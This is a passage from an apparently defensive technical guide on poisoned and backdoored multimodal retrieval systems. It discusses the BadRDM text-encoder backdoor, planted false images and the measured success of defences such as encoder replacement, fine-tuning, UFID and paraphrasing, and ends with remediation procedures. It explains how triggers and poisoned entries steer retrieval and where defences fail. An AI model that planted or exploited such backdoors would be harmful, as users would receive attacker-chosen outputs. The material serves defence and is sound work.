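The BadRDM backdoor is only in the text encoder, so replacing that encoder with OpenAI's original should remove it. The supplied embeddings should still work.

Fang and colleagues expect the attack to fail with a clean retriever, but this is an inference from how the attack works, and they didn't test it. If they are right, the attack's success rate should fall to near the 0.54% they measured for an unpoisoned system. The user would lose only the small improvement in image quality that came with the poisoned encoder.

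The team has to replace the encoder everywhere the program uses it, including in the step that embeds the prompt for the generator. The team should also check which file the program loads.

Swapping the encoder fails in several situations:

- The provider retrained the image encoder too, so the supplied embeddings no longer fit standard CLIP.
- The planted picture really does match the request, as the edited Rembrandt does.
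- The attacker has found ordinary words that lead a clean retriever to the planted picture, as JOB does.
- The collection contains scans or documents that standard CLIP searches badly, so the user needs a specialised retriever.

In the last case, a team with captioned pictures could start from OpenAI's CLIP and train it further on its own data.

A team that has the pictures can go further and recompute all the embeddings. Checking every supplied vector would take the same computation, so the team has no reason to keep them. By the earlier estimates, recomputing them costs less than $300 even for 20 million pictures. Afterwards, every vector belongs to a real picture, and the search and the generator use the same vectors.

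Recomputing the embeddings with a different encoder also weakens attacks that depend on pixel changes, but it doesn't help against plausible false images. Ha and colleagues adjusted images for CLIP and tested them in a system that used OpenCLIP. On MultimodalQA, the share of questions that received the attacker's answer fell from 56.8% to 32.8% for the adjusted images, but rose from 22.4% to 27.2% for false images without any adjustment. The new encoder therefore removed most of what the attacker had gained from the pixel changes. When the system also used a second model to re-rank the results by their captions, changing the encoder hardly helped even against the adjusted images, whose success rate fell only from 48.8% to 46.4%.

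An RDM can't simply use another encoder, because its generator was trained on CLIP embeddings. A developer could search with a newer encoder and still pass the CLIP embeddings of the results to the generator, but would have to store two vectors per picture.

### Repairing a poisoned retriever

Some users may want to keep the provider's retriever and train the backdoor out of it. Fang and colleagues tested three ways to do this and two defences that act on each request. All the figures are for text-to-image generation.

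| Defence | What it does | Attack success | FID | CLIP-FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 96.4% | 21.6 | 3.7 |
| Benign fine-tuning | Trains the text encoder further on clean data | 81.0% | 18.7 | 5.7 |
| CleanCLIP | Uses a training method designed to break links to a trigger | 90.3% | 19.2 | 5.9 |
| Unlearning | Tries to erase the backdoor directly | 90.2% | 22.6 | 4.4 |
| UFID | Rejects suspicious requests | 40.5% | 21.6 | 3.7 |
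| TextPerturb | Changes the wording of each request | 96.3% | 26.3 | 7.9 |

Benign fine-tuning, which trains the encoder further on clean captions, was the simplest repair and worked best, but the attack still succeeded four times out of five. Clean captions don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change how the encoder handles triggered prompts. The effect on image quality is unclear, because fine-tuning improved FID but worsened CLIP-FID.

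Repair therefore makes little sense for anyone who can use the original encoder. It also requires clean training data and a graphics processor, while the original is free to download. For a specialised retriever with no clean original, fine-tuning is better than leaving it as it is, but training a clean CLIP on the same data would probably be safer and take similar effort.

### Screening requests

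UFID was the most effective defence in the table. It changes a request in several ways, generates a picture from each version and checks whether the pictures are suspiciously alike. Changing the wording of a normal request changes the picture, but a strong trigger keeps producing the attacker's scene. The extra pictures add to the cost of every request. With four of them, a run on the hosted RDM would cost about $0.24 instead of $0.048.

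A 40.5% success rate is still high for a public service. If each attempt had an independent chance of success, an attacker who tried three different triggered prompts would have a 79% chance of succeeding at least once. The table gives UFID exactly the same image quality as no defence, but image quality doesn't measure how many normal requests UFID rejects, and a service would need that figure before using it.

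Fang and colleagues also tested whether two general anomaly detectors, activation clustering and isolation forest, could separate triggered requests from normal ones by their embeddings. When set to flag 5% of normal requests, the detectors caught 16.4% and 21.3% of triggered ones, respectively. If a service received 10,000 requests a day and ten contained the trigger, the better detector would raise about 500 false alarms and catch about two of the ten.

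A team that must keep a specialised retriever could use standard CLIP to check its results, provided the image embeddings are still compatible with standard CLIP. In the three-image example, the poisoned retriever returns C for the triggered query, but standard CLIP scores C at 0.00 and A at 0.98. A gap that large would be a good reason to stop the request. This check is untested and would also flag disagreements not caused by poisoning, which are likely in subjects where CLIP performs badly.

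TextPerturb, which changes words in the prompt to disrupt the trigger, did not weaken the attack and gave normal users worse pictures. Liu and colleagues had slightly better results when GPT-4 paraphrased the text of each question. On InfoSeek, the success rate of planted pairs with generated pictures fell from 94% to 74%. On OVEN it fell only from 88% to 87%, and attacks that reused the user's own photograph still succeeded 95% of the time on both databases. Paraphrasing doesn't change the photograph submitted with the question, so the search still finds the planted copy.

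### Changing how the system uses its results

Liu and colleagues also tried searching with the user's photograph alone, with the text alone, and with each separately before merging the results.

| Search method | Attack success, generated picture | Attack success, user's own photograph | Correct answers without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph and text together | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| Photograph only | 60% | 85% | 35% |
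| Text only | 75% | 40% | 15% |
| Separate searches, merged results | 65% | 85% | 60% |

These defences do more harm than good. A question like "Which building is this?" depends on the photograph, because the words alone could match thousands of entries. Merging the results limits the damage but still loses more than a third of the correct answers. The test used only 20 questions per database, so each question counts for five percentage points, but the losses are too large to be due to chance.

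Retrieving more pictures reduces the attack's success only modestly. Liang and colleagues took 180 cases in which the edited image ranked first and gave the generator the top three results instead of one. The attack's average success rate fell from 70.6% to 63.1%, with drops ranging from 3.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B to 11.1 for Llama 4 Maverick. The effect was probably small because the other two pictures came from a collection of everyday photographs and often had nothing to do with the question. It could be larger in a database with several genuine pictures of the same subject.

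Some systems retrieve several candidates and have a second model choose the most relevant. Ha and colleagues didn't set out to test defences, but their results show that this step can help the attacker. On MultimodalQA, false image-caption pairs made without access to the retriever succeeded for 22.4% of questions when the system used the top result directly, and for 40.0% when LLaVA chose from the top five using pictures and captions. With Qwen-VL-Chat, success rose from 26.4% to 46.4%. A planted pair only had to reach the top five, where its false caption looked more relevant than the genuine ones because the attacker had written it to answer the question.

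A judge that checks the final answer has a similar weakness. In their document experiments, Shereen and colleagues use a vision-language model to rate whether the answer addresses the question, whether the retrieved pages are relevant and whether the answer follows from them. An answer copied from a convincing false page would pass all three checks. The judge is better suited to detecting hubs that make a system refuse every question, since a refusal doesn't address the question.

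Comparing the model's answer with the one it gives without any images would catch some false images, but it would also flag many useful ones. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, accurate images corrected the model's answer to at least a third of the questions, and this check would flag each of those corrections.

Newer defences try to stop one bad entry from affecting how the system uses the others. IRAG, which Ruikun Luo and three co-authors published in 2026 (a different team from the one behind ImageSentinel), isolates the retrieved image-text entries to limit the effect of poisoned text, according to Liang and colleagues. A simple way to use isolation would be to answer the question three times, with a different retrieved picture each time, and keep the most common answer. Two genuine pictures that agree would outvote one false one, but the false one would decide the answer if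 the other two showed nothing relevant and produced no answer. A provider who planted three matching entries would decide the answer every time. Isolation therefore works best when the database contains several independent pictures of each subject, which is least likely for rare subjects.

*Trust Before Fusion* (Eletter, Aijaz and Nakov, 2026) instead uses the reliability of the sources to choose between three candidate answers: one based on the model's own knowledge, one on text alone, and one on text and pictures together. This could suit a system that draws on many websites. It is less useful to someone who downloads one collection, unless the collection records where each picture was first published, because every entry comes from the same provider.

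### A procedure for a small team that has the images

Suppose a team has downloaded 350,000 captioned pictures for a program that answers questions about buildings. The team can do the following in about two working days, with roughly $50 of computing time.

1. Keep the pictures and discard the supplied embeddings, index and retriever. Discard the captions as well if a trusted model can write new ones, because the provider's wording can steer the search and make false claims.
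2. Remove exact duplicates by hash and near-duplicates by perceptual hash. Keep a list of what was removed, since a cluster of copies around one subject may be a sign of tampering.
3. Download CLIP from OpenAI, embed the remaining pictures and build a new index. The embedding takes an hour at most.
4. Run a vision-language model over the collection, for about ten hours at the speed assumed above. It should flag unwanted content and, if the team kept the captions, any that don't fit their pictures. At one false alarm per thousand, a person would have 350 pictures to review.
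5. Write 200 questions about the buildings that matter most, including obscure ones, and have a person look at the top three results for each. At 20 seconds per picture, this takes a little over three hours. The person should compare the relevant details with a source that doesn't depend on the provider, then replace any false picture and add genuine ones where the results are poor.
6. In normal use, pass three pictures to the generator instead of one and reject results with unusually low or high similarity. Save the identifiers of the pictures behind each answer.

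Checking real questions is the only step likely to find a carefully edited photograph, but it covers only the buildings on the list. The program shouldn't rely on one downloaded picture to answer a question such as whether a building has a second fire exit, where a wrong answer could cause serious harm.

### A procedure for a team that has only embeddings

A team that downloads a file of 20 million embeddings like those in the RDM release can compute the embeddings itself if the file lists a source image and crop coordinates for each entry. It recreates the crops from OpenImages and uses the provider's file only as a list of crops. This is the safest option, but it requires downloading several terabytes.

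A team that can't do this can still reduce the risk:

1. Replace the supplied text encoder with OpenAI's, using the version that matches the length of the embeddings, and try it on a few dozen ordinary prompts.
2. Pick 300 entries at random, fetch their source pictures, recompute the embeddings and compare. The cosines should be very close to 1. If all 300 match, the team can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the entries are wrong. If most don't match, the provider probably used a different image encoder, and the team should stop there.
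3. Build a new index from the embeddings so that the search and the generator use the same vectors.
4. Run the hub test with 10,000 captions, then search for subjects that must never appear and delete the nearest entries.
5. Check each remaining entry the first time the search returns it. The program fetches the source picture, recomputes the embedding and removes the entry if the picture is missing or doesn't match.

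The random sample tests the encoder, not the individual entries. If four of 20 million pictures are planted, a sample of 300 has about a one in 17,000 chance of including any of them. Checking each entry the first time the search returns it addresses this, because a planted picture can't affect an output before then. A service that handles 1,000 prompts a day and retrieves four entries for each would check at most 4,000 pictures a day, and fewer as the search returned entries already checked.

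This check should catch the four generated pictures that Fang and colleagues planted, because no photograph in OpenImages would match their embeddings. It works only if the source pictures come from someone other than the provider. If the provider hosts them too, a match only shows that the provider's files agree with each other. The check also delays the first request that uses an entry and discards genuine entries whose source has gone offline.

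Some databases, such as the synthetic embeddings offered with the hosted RDM, have no source pictures. For those, the team can still replace the text encoder, look for hubs and search by subject. It can also use the RDM to generate a picture from each suspicious vector to see roughly what it represents. At 35 seconds a picture, this is feasible for a few hundred entries, but 20 million would take about 22 years. The team should therefore use such a database only where a wrong picture does little harm, for example to try out artistic styles.
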